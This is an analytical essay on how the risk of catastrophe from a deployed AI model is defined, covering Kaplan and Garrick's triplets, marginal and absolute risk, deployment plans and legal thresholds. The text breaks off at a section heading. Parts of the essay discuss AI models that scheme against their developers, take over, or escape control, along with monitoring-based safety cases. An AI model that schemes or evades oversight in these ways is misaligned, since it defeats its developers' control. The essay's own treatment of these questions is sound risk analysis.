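# Whether the chance of catastrophe from a deployed AI model has an agreed meaning

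## Models, deployment plans and statements of risk

Risk assessment for advanced AI means trying to work out, before a company releases a model, what harm could follow and how likely that harm is. People who compare safety measures for AI often speak of "holding risk constant". For instance, they ask which of two ways of releasing a model costs less, or serves customers better, at the same risk of catastrophe. They assume that a model released in a certain way has a single probability of causing a catastrophe, which everyone can refer to even if nobody knows it exactly, but critics reply that no such figure exists.

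### One model, two plans

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. Under one of the European definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model likewise needs further components to become a system. The public therefore almost always uses a model as part of a system, under a deployment plan that sets out who may use the model, for what, with what access, at what scale and under which safety measures. A safety measure is any step taken to reduce the chance or size of harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring use or restricting access.

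Suppose a developer has just finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and at laboratory biology. The developer could choose a wide plan, offering the model to anyone with an account but using strong filters to stop most requests about hacking or dangerous biology. Or it could choose a narrow plan, offering the model only to a few hundred approved laboratories and security firms, with weaker filters so that they can do their work. Fewer people would have access under the narrow plan, but they could use much more of what the model can do, and one of them might turn out to be dishonest or have a password stolen.

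One set of trained weights can be deployed under several plans at once, so a statement about a model's risk is incomplete unless it specifies the plan. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to all customers with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier catches a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers on. For both versions, the company keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. It kept this arrangement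 for the next versions in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the approval programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

A much older distinction supports the same point. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) separate a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood of actual harm. The ocean is a hazard, for example, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, and note that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. In these terms, the finished model is closer to a hazard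 than to a risk.

### Risk as a list

Kaplan and Garrick worked mostly on examples from nuclear power, and their definition is still a standard one in engineering. A risk analysis, they say, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer takes the form of a triplet, (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

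*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

The scenarios are really categories of scenario, and they must not overlap, so that no event turns up twice. Critics of an early reactor study had objected that any such list leaves out the accidents that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category for everything else and giving it a probability like the rest. Part of the evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. (This is worth a good deal for a type of reactor with decades of operation behind it, and much less for a model that is a few months old.)

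Such a list might look like this for the two plans over one year. The numbers are invented, and each way the year could go falls into at most one row.

| What can happen | Deaths | Chance under the wide plan | Chance under the narrow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital network | 10 | 100 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
| Attack on a power grid | 2,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Anything not on the list | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
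| Release of an engineered virus | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

To get a single probability of catastrophe from the table, an assessor (any person or body that estimates the risk of a deployment) chooses a threshold of harm and adds up the chances in the rows that meet it. The right threshold is disputed, but here a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 + 1 + 1, or 10 in 10,000, under the wide plan and 4 + 1 + 5, also 10 in 10,000, under the narrow plan. Since both plans carry a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, someone comparing them "at constant risk" could treat them as equally risky.

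But the two lists differ, and which plan is riskier depends on where the line is drawn. At 100,000 deaths, the narrow plan is five times as risky as the wide one, while at 10 deaths the wide plan is riskier, at 110 in 10,000 against 30. Kaplan and Garrick would plot the chance of at least *x* deaths against *x* for each plan, and call the resulting curve the risk. The two curves coincide over a middle range of *x*, but the wide plan's curve is higher for small disasters and the narrow plan's is higher for huge ones. In such a case, they say, neither risk is simply bigger than the other.

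Another common way to summarize the list is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the products. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives this expected value as one of several measures that the triplets allow. Here it comes to about 103 deaths a year for the wide plan and about 502 for the narrow plan, almost entirely because of the virus. The plans are equal by the first summary, but the narrow plan is nearly five times worse by expected value. Kaplan and Garrick dislike expected value as well, because it treats a one in a million chance of a million deaths as the same as one certain death, and they think the two are clearly different.

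A single figure also doesn't show how sure the assessor is. Two assessors might estimate how often a catastrophe would follow if the same deployment were repeated many times. One is confident that the answer is 10 times in 10,000. The other thinks it is either 1 or 19 times in 10,000, with equal probability. Both report one in a thousand, because 10 is the average of 1 and 19. A good test of the filters might show the second assessor which of the two cases holds, but the first would learn very little from it. Kaplan and Garrick represent this uncertainty with a family of curves instead of a single curve, and attach a degree of confidence to each. What kind of probability that confidence is, and whose, is a separate question.

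The single figure can still be useful, because a developer must eventually decide whether to release the model, and the full list does not settle that decision. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the curves can be reduced to a number, but they object to how much information this loses.

### Residual, absolute and marginal risk

Two assessors who consider the same scenarios can also report different figures because they are counting different portions of the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms. Inherent risk is the risk before any safety measures, and residual risk is what remains once the planned measures are in place. If a wide release without filters would add 50 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered virus, and filters would reduce this to 1 in 10,000, the inherent risk is 50 in 10,000 and the residual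 risk is 1 in 10,000.

Absolute risk is the whole risk of a harm in the world, whatever its source. Somebody might release an engineered virus without any help from the new model. Say the chance of that is 20 in 10,000 a year. Then the absolute risk is 21 in 10,000 under the wide plan and 25 in 10,000 under the narrow plan. (Kaplan and Garrick use "absolute risk" for something else, a risk that does not depend on who is assessing it.)

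Marginal risk is the change in risk a model causes, measured against a stated baseline. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Compared with a world without the new model, the wide plan adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of a virus, and the narrow plan adds 5 in 10,000. The narrow plan is therefore five times worse in marginal risk but about a fifth worse in absolute risk. Both comparisons are correct, so a developer and a critic who use different ones can argue at length while agreeing on all the facts.

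A "residual" risk figure already accounts for safety measures. A "marginal" figure covers only the risk the model adds, while an "absolute" figure also includes risk from other sources. A figure can be both residual and marginal, as the 1 in 10,000 figure is.

A marginal risk figure depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and case studies to estimate the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, then estimates what the models add. It notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI have no such baseline. Developers do not agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, with earlier states of the world, with a company's own previous model and with competitors' models. The choice changes the result for Fable 5's fallback, in which an older model answers requests caught by a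 filter. Those answers add almost no risk compared with a world where the older model is already on sale, but compared with a world without language models, they add whatever risk the older model adds.

A baseline that moves up with each release can also hide a large rise in absolute risk. If ten successive models each raise some risk by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the absolute risk ends up more than two and a half times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of growth, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall them.

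### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Older industries express theirs as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

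AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safety measures, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help. Developers use these thresholds as a proxy for risk because they can test ability directly, whereas estimating risk also requires judging who the attackers are and how well the targets can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect this wider context.

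In the running example, the wide plan and the narrow plan contain the same model, so the model crosses a given capability threshold under both plans or neither. The developer can use the threshold to tell that safeguards are due, but not which plan is safer. A risk threshold could in principle pass one plan and fail the other, but only if someone can estimate each plan's risk.

### What people want the number for

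Decision-makers use a risk number in at least three ways: to decide whether to release a model, to compare two deployment plans, and to choose among safety measures. They often use the same number for all three, though each use requires something different from it.

To decide whether to release a model, an assessor needs to know the level of risk. How accurate the estimate must be depends on how far it is from the threshold. If the threshold is one in a hundred and the estimate is one in a thousand, the true risk could be almost ten times the estimate without changing the decision. Close to the threshold, a small error can change it. A plan can also be well under the threshold and still be the wrong choice. Kaplan and Garrick argue that nobody sensible accepts any risk except in return for a benefit, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available in a safer way.

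To compare two plans, an assessor needs to know which is riskier, and perhaps by what ratio, but not the absolute chance of catastrophe under either. If the assessor has overestimated the number of capable attackers threefold, and this triples every chance in the table, the ratio between the wide and narrow plans stays the same. Errors that affect only one plan do change the ratio. For example, too much confidence in the strong filters makes only the wide plan look safer than it is. The comparison is also meaningless unless both figures refer to the same event, period and baseline.

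To choose among safety measures, a developer needs to know how much each would change the risk and what it would cost, and the loss of the full list matters most for this choice. Suppose the developer in the narrow plan can afford either a better biology filter, which would halve the chance of the virus, or a better cybersecurity filter, which would halve the chance of the attack on the grid, but not both. The two filters have nearly the same effect on the probability of catastrophe, since the biology filter would lower it from 10 in 10,000 to 7.5 and the cybersecurity filter would lower it to 8. But the biology filter would save an expected 250 lives a year, while the cybersecurity filter would save fewer than one.

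Safeguards can also block harmless requests. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. For Fable 5.2 the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than for Fable 5.1, and says that the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. The risk may still have changed, because robustness describes only the filters, and the model behind them is now stronger. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities there.

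## The argument that there is no shared risk to hold constant

A developer can use a better filter to lower the chance of catastrophe, or to give customers a better service by blocking fewer harmless requests. Suppose that the wide plan has a 10 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and that its filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. A better filter that still blocked 5% might cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 in 10,000. The developer could instead loosen the new filter until it blocks only 3% of harmless requests and the chance of catastrophe is back at 10 in 10,000. Critics object to the claim that this second option keeps the risk the same.

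An early essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, describes such a trade-off between safety and efficiency, which users face if developers can't always build systems that have both. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is a tool for exploring whether breakthroughs in safety always lead to safer systems. They might not, because people may take more risks with a system once it is safer, as *Notes on risk compensation* explains.

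### Safety against usefulness

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published by Redwood Research in June 2026, Buck Shlegeris gives a recent account of the reasoning. Redwood is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of powerful AI and ways to reduce them. In this model, a developer is willing to give up only so much usefulness for safety. On a graph of the developer's options, with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other, the best options form the Pareto frontier, along which the developer cannot get more safety without losing some usefulness. Somebody who wants more safety can invent better measures, which push the whole frontier outwards, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Shlegeris calls increasing the safety budget. A large enough increase might mean not releasing a model at all.

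Shlegeris describes two cases in which people might use the model. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares your beliefs and preferences exactly but has to deploy anyway, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if the competitor caught up. In the second, which he calls "limited political will", the developer cares much less than you do about the risks that worry you, but you have some influence over it. For example, you might be a valuable employee who threatens to quit. The developer then agrees to changes up to a fixed total burden, and you choose the ones that improve safety the most within that limit.

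"Safety" is easy to interpret in the case of the rushed developer because that case assumes only one set of beliefs. Under limited political will, usefulness means how good an outcome is by the standards the developer uses to make decisions, and safety means how good it is according to you, where "you" are whoever wants more safety. Shlegeris acknowledges that the model ignores disagreement among people who worry about AI. If two such people disagree about which dangers are likely, each needs a separate safety axis, and a change that keeps safety constant on one axis may lower it on the other.

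Shlegeris thinks the model also fails when people with other beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, put pressure on the developer. For instance, outside risk assessors have to make arguments that seem reasonable to their audience, so the company will improve whatever those arguments cover. He expects some situations to fit the model and others not to, and thinks those that fit badly are plausibly more important.

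A law could in principle set one limit for everyone by forbidding companies to impose more than some percentage of takeover risk a year. Each company would then look for the cheapest way to stay under the limit, and the trade-off would be efficient again. Shlegeris finds this implausible. He expects companies to impose a risk of 10% or 20% a year, and a government that agreed with him would do something far more drastic than argue over which of the two to allow. If a law does set a limit and a company assesses its risk as below it, he will almost surely think that the assessment is inaccurate, not that the limit is too high. The two sides would then share a limit but compare it with different estimates.

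In an appendix, Shlegeris gives three ways to define the two terms:

- Safety is the chance that the developer's AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions (actions in pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend), and usefulness is the chance that other people cause none.
- Usefulness is the speed of the developer's progress, so that a safety measure might cost as much as slowing down all its staff and computers by 20%.
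- Safety is how well things can be expected to go if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers, and usefulness is how well they can be expected to go if it isn't. Redwood's researchers then approximate safety by the chance of a catastrophe given that the model is scheming.

The choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to hold safety constant, though he says it hardly matters for his argument, because any of these definitions can describe what a reasonable developer would do. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of scheming, a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it schemes, and no chance otherwise. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.02, or 20 in 10,000. If better training halved the chance of scheming, the overall chance would fall to 10 in 10,000, but the chance of catastrophe given scheming would stay at 2%. The developer could truthfully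 report either that the risk had halved or that it had not changed, depending on which definition it used.

### The argument step by step

Critics have made parts of this argument separately, but no one seems to have published the whole, so the version below is a reconstruction. The closest forerunner is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. But they are writing about forecasts for the whole world, not about one company's deployment. They also accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and that companies may find estimates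 of extinction risk helpful. They object that these estimates are too unreliable to justify public policy.

A reader went further in a comment under the essay, arguing that probabilities are entirely useless for AI risk because it has no baseline. The reader wrote that asteroid risk can be estimated by leaving out any efforts to divert the asteroid, and that climate change has a reasonably clear business-as-usual scenario, but that AI companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. The reader's conclusion goes too far for a single deployment, because the baseline can be a world in which the developer never releases the model.

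The full argument goes like this:

1. To say that risk is held constant is to say that two combinations of model, plan and safety measures have the same value of some risk function.
2. That function has a definite value only if somebody has fixed the event, the baseline and the kind of probability.
3. The people who use the phrase share no such function.
4. So a speaker who says that risk is constant is reporting only their own estimate.

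For marginal risk, the function is

*R*(*m*, *d*, *s*) = *P*(*E* | *m*, *d*, *s*) − *P*(*E* | *B*),

where *m* is the model, *s* the safety measures, *d* the rest of the deployment plan, *E* a catastrophe within a stated period and *B* the baseline world. (For absolute risk, leave out the last term.) Holding risk constant means changing *m*, *d* or *s* in such a way that *R* stays the same. But people who say "at constant risk" seldom specify *E*, *B* or the kind of probability that *P* stands for.

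Few people would dispute that risk depends on more than the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions by looking at a model alone. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends safety measures that work on the model itself. Both can be right, because the effect of changing a model still depends on where and how people use it.

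The baseline causes more trouble. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that six companies say they consider rivals' models when judging how much risk their own models add: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Suppose a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. A plan that used to add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered virus might now add almost nothing, although the developer has changed neither the model nor the plan. The developer could then weaken its own filters until the plan added 1 in 10,000 again, and truthfully say that its marginal risk was the same as before.

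People can specify the event and the period when they try. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, calculates the chance that AI systems, acting on their own, cause an unacceptable outcome during a set deployment window. The calculation assumes that a developer who sees a clear and competent attempt at catastrophe will withdraw all its AI systems until the safety case passes review again. The chance of disaster is then roughly the chance of at least one competent attempt in the window, multiplied by the chance that, if there is one, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If these chances are 5% and 2%, the result is 0.1%.

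Not all companies use this kind of quantity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and a factor for observability. If two hazards are equally likely and severe, the one that is harder to detect scores higher. A company could therefore hold this score constant while a catastrophe became more likely, as long as it got better at detecting the hazard.

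Two papers from October 2026 use one group's estimate to model the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* both take their reference figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance is 75% over a period of very fast progress. They convert it into a cumulative hazard *H*, which adds up each month's chance of catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened already. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

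Suppose a government wants to keep the probability below 5%, which means an *H* of about 0.05. An assessor who starts from 75% would say *H* has to fall to about a twenty-seventh of its value, while one who starts from 10% would say it only has to halve. They can agree on every equation and still disagree about whether a given amount of safety research is enough. They would also have trouble settling this by experiment, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* counts hazard only during the fast progress and assumes the danger ends with it, so an assessor who expects the danger to last longer is estimating the chance of a different event.

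Even if nobody shares a risk function, the word "only" in the conclusion is too strong. A developer may have unpublished test results, which would make its estimate evidence for everyone else. The argument also doesn't apply to Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer, who by assumption agrees with you about the risks.

### Four ways to read the missing function

The argument depends on the claim that people share no risk function, which is ambiguous. It could mean that there is no fact about the risk, or that there is a fact but nobody knows it. It could also mean that the risk is relative to who assesses it, or just that people share a concept of the risk but disagree about how high it is.

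If there is no fact about the chance of catastrophe, "constant risk" is meaningless even as a report of the speaker's own estimate, because there is nothing to estimate. But parts of the problem do have definite answers. Given a neural network, a distribution of inputs and a test for catastrophic output, the probability that a random input leads to such an output is a number, even if it is hard to calculate. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, is looking for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures of this kind. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the quantity to be predicted as "mathematically well-defined".

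A deployment is much less tidy, because nobody can write down the distribution of everything that customers and criminals will ask a model to do next year. But the lack of a perfect set of past cases isn't enough to prove that there is no number to find outside the network. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is never one clearly correct set of past cases, even for car accidents, where an estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data. They say that AI differs from such cases only in degree. Someone who thinks there is no fact about the risk also can't call a company's risk assessment inaccurate, as Shlegeris expects to do.

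If there is a fact about the risk that nobody knows, the phrase makes sense, but the speaker has little basis for using it. Somebody who says that two sealed boxes weigh the same has said something true or false about the boxes, even if nobody has weighed them. On this reading, the critique is wrong about what the phrase means, though a listener would still be wise to treat the claim as a guess. The reading suits the network better than the whole deployment, because the answer about the network is already determined, even though nobody has computed it. Whether next year's customers and attackers also have a fixed probability of causing a catastrophe depends on what kind of probability is meant.

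Risk could instead be relative to an assessor, as "on the left" is relative to where somebody is standing. Safety has this form in Shlegeris's case of limited political will. Kaplan and Garrick use "absolute risk" for the opposite, a risk that is the same for every assessor. If risk is relative, the critique is right, and "the risk is constant" is incomplete until the speaker adds "according to me". But this reading makes it hard to explain why people argue about risk. Two people facing each other stop disagreeing about whether a door is on the left once they notice where each of them is standing. A developer that puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 and a critic who puts it at 1 in 10 still disagree after noticing that each is giving their own estimate. Shlegeris says that if the developer shares the critic's values, a core strategy is to produce evidence that convinces the developer of the risk.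 Different people's estimates can still be of the same event, and evidence can bring them closer together.

The remaining reading is that people agree on what the chance means and disagree about how high it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) fits this reading well. The institute thinks that, at the field's current level of understanding, disaster is the most likely result if anyone creates artificial superintelligence. It invites companies that think the chance is acceptably low to quantify their beliefs so that others can criticize them. This invitation would be pointless if the companies' numbers measured something else.

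Some reviewers have also reached agreement. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker recalls that reviewers of the team's risk report disagreed on some details but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low. One reviewer might have had 1 in 1,000 in mind and another 1 in 100,000, so their agreement isn't evidence that they shared an estimate. But people with different estimates can agree that a risk is below some limit.

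A shared concept is most plausible where somebody has spelled out the question, as in the calculation about catastrophe attempts. After tests of the developer's monitoring, two assessors might both accept that an attempt would have a 2% chance of succeeding. If one puts the chance of a competent attempt at 5% and the other at 0.5%, their totals are 10 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, and they know that they disagree about how likely an attempt is. The critique is strongest against ordinary use, where nobody has spelled out the question. One person may be thinking of attacks by customers and the other of AI takeover, and they may not notice. A clear definition would fix that confusion, but it would not remove the tenfold difference between the two assessors, let alone the hundredfold differences among forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI.

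### Disputed values and agreed measurements

People have often disagreed about quantities that were real. The first estimates of the speed of light, in the 1670s, were roughly a quarter too low, but they were estimates of the same speed that physicists later measured accurately. So a defender of "constant risk" can say that a wide range of risk estimates shows only that the science is young.

Critics can reply that physical constants came with an agreed way of measuring them. Anyone who doubted the early figure for the speed of light could time the eclipses of Jupiter's moons again, and physicists later measured the speed on the ground by different methods and got converging results. The obvious check for a deployed model, waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, provides very little evidence. If one assessor puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100, the first gives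 a year without a catastrophe a probability of 99.9% and the second gives it 99%. Such a year therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.009. It would take roughly 250 years without a catastrophe, or 250 comparable deployments of a year each, to favour it by a factor of ten.

Checking the assessors' records on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. The first reports it exactly, and the second does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A 95% chance of detecting that the first forecaster is better would require scoring about a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster with an excellent record could still habitually and greatly exaggerate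 very small risks.

People can agree on how to estimate the risk of an event that they have never observed. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. From these they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and extrapolate to larger impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would need to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and how people govern it.

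People can understand "the chance that this deployment kills at least 1,000 people within a year" before anyone can measure it, just as they understood what a speed was before anyone could time light, so this reply doesn't make the phrase meaningless. But the defender can't assume that estimates of this chance will converge as estimates of the speed of light did, because no comparable method of measurement exists yet.

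In the meantime, developers could publish their evidence without agreeing on a number. Ryan Greenblatt proposes this in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), partly because people disagree so much about the risks. A company would report relevant incidents, whether it had kept its commitments, and what its employees think about the risks, but would not have to state a level of risk. Outside reviewers with no financial interest would comment on the report. Greenblatt discusses the objection that companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it, and that if they don't have to argue that a model is safe, a lack of compelling evidence of danger may be taken as permission to go ahead. He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects that emphasising safety cases would by default lead them to write bad ones.

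## Which event counts as a catastrophe caused by the model

Two assessors can agree about everything that will happen after a release and still report different chances of catastrophe, because the phrase "a catastrophe caused by the model" is underspecified. It doesn't specify how bad the event has to be, what part the model has to play in it, or by when it has to happen. It also doesn't specify whether to count one model or a whole industry, or which alternative world to compare the outcome with. Legislators, survey designers and developers have all had to make some of these choices, and they have made them differently.

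### How bad the event has to be

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

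California legislators chose the figure of 50 during drafting. A State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that set the limit at more than 100 people, but by September 2025 the Assembly was working with more than 50. New York also lowered its limit. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the National Law Review summarizes, forbade large developers to deploy a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the final version, replaces the old text and adopts California's definition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster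 notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage.

An incident that kills 60 people counts as a catastrophe under the new, lower limit but not under the old one. The chance of a catastrophe therefore rose when legislators lowered the limit, although no model had become more dangerous.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no figure for how large the impact must be. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of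 mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Manipulation could do enormous damage to a democracy without killing anyone, so a threshold based on deaths would exclude it.

Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but they may answer with words such as "moderate" or "critical", and they define their own risk tiers. Two companies could both report a moderate risk of cyberattack and have very different attacks in mind. Their published policies do little to clarify this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve of these policies with practice in older industries, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

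A recent survey of experts used a far higher threshold. It classed a harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. In late 2025, researchers surveyed 272 experts from several countries in three rounds, using the Delphi method, which lets panelists revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. For each of 24 kinds of risk, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons development, the experts estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas such as physical injury, financial loss and democratic norms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains the questions.

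The experts estimated the risks for 2025 to 2030 under two assumptions. Under business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, they still put all 24 risks above 5% and five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. MIT comments that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks for managing risk.

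These numbers can't be combined into a chance that some catastrophe will happen, because the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but if a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, it would be only 10%. The numbers also aren't mainly estimates of mass death. An expert who gives inequality and unemployment a chance of more than 10% is probably thinking of financial losses or lasting damage to society, not a million deaths. And the experts were judging all the AI in the world, so we can infer little from their answers about any one company's release.

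The survey's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, but its financial threshold is only 100 times as high. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be 2,000 times California's threshold for deaths but well below the survey's, though it would probably exceed the survey's financial threshold. A cyberattack that stopped payments across a continent could exceed both financial thresholds and kill very few people. An assessor who switches from one definition to the other therefore changes the mix of disasters that count, as well as how large they must be.

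### What part the model has to play

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to solve one difficult step in making a pathogen, and the pathogen kills thousands of people. On a strict view, the model caused the disaster only if the disaster would not have happened without it. Meta took this view in its February 2025 safety framework, in a passage that GovAI reprints. A model meets Meta's critical threshold if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

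California's test requires only a material contribution, and does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material. A getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if the gang could easily have found another driver. Similarly, a model can contribute to a catastrophe that would have happened without it, and so meet California's test but not Meta's.

While drafting the RAISE Act, New York's legislators tried several tests for when a developer is responsible for harm that a person commits with a model's help. Under an early Senate print of the bill, a developer was responsible only if its activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to do the harm. A later version, quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the person's conduct to be a foreseeable consequence of those activities.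 The final act has neither passage. The early test is closer to a risk assessor's work, because an assessor can estimate before a release how much easier a model makes an attack. A court applying the later test would have to trace how a particular attack happened.

The European code goes further in this direction by including among its risks significantly lowering the barriers for people who want to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model that lowered those barriers for a thousand people would raise the chance of an attack even if none of them ever attacked anyone, just as drunk driving raises the chance of a crash even when the driver gets home safely.

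A model can also make a catastrophe more likely without taking part in it. Thieves might steal its weights and use them to train a more dangerous model. Its developer might use it to build a successor that inherits an unnoticed flaw. Or a competitor, afraid of falling behind, might release a badly tested model of its own. The experts in the MIT survey put competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms, but a race between companies isn't a single incident caused by one model.

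California's definition covers some of these cases. It includes theft, because it applies to a developer's storage and internal use of a model as well as its deployment. It might also cover the provoked competitor, because the incident has to involve "a frontier model" and not necessarily the same one. But a court would have to decide whether provoking a rival is a material contribution. An assessor who includes all these later effects could easily estimate a chance several times higher than one who counts only what customers do with the model. The higher estimate would also be much harder to check, because it depends on how other companies behave.

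### By when, and counting what

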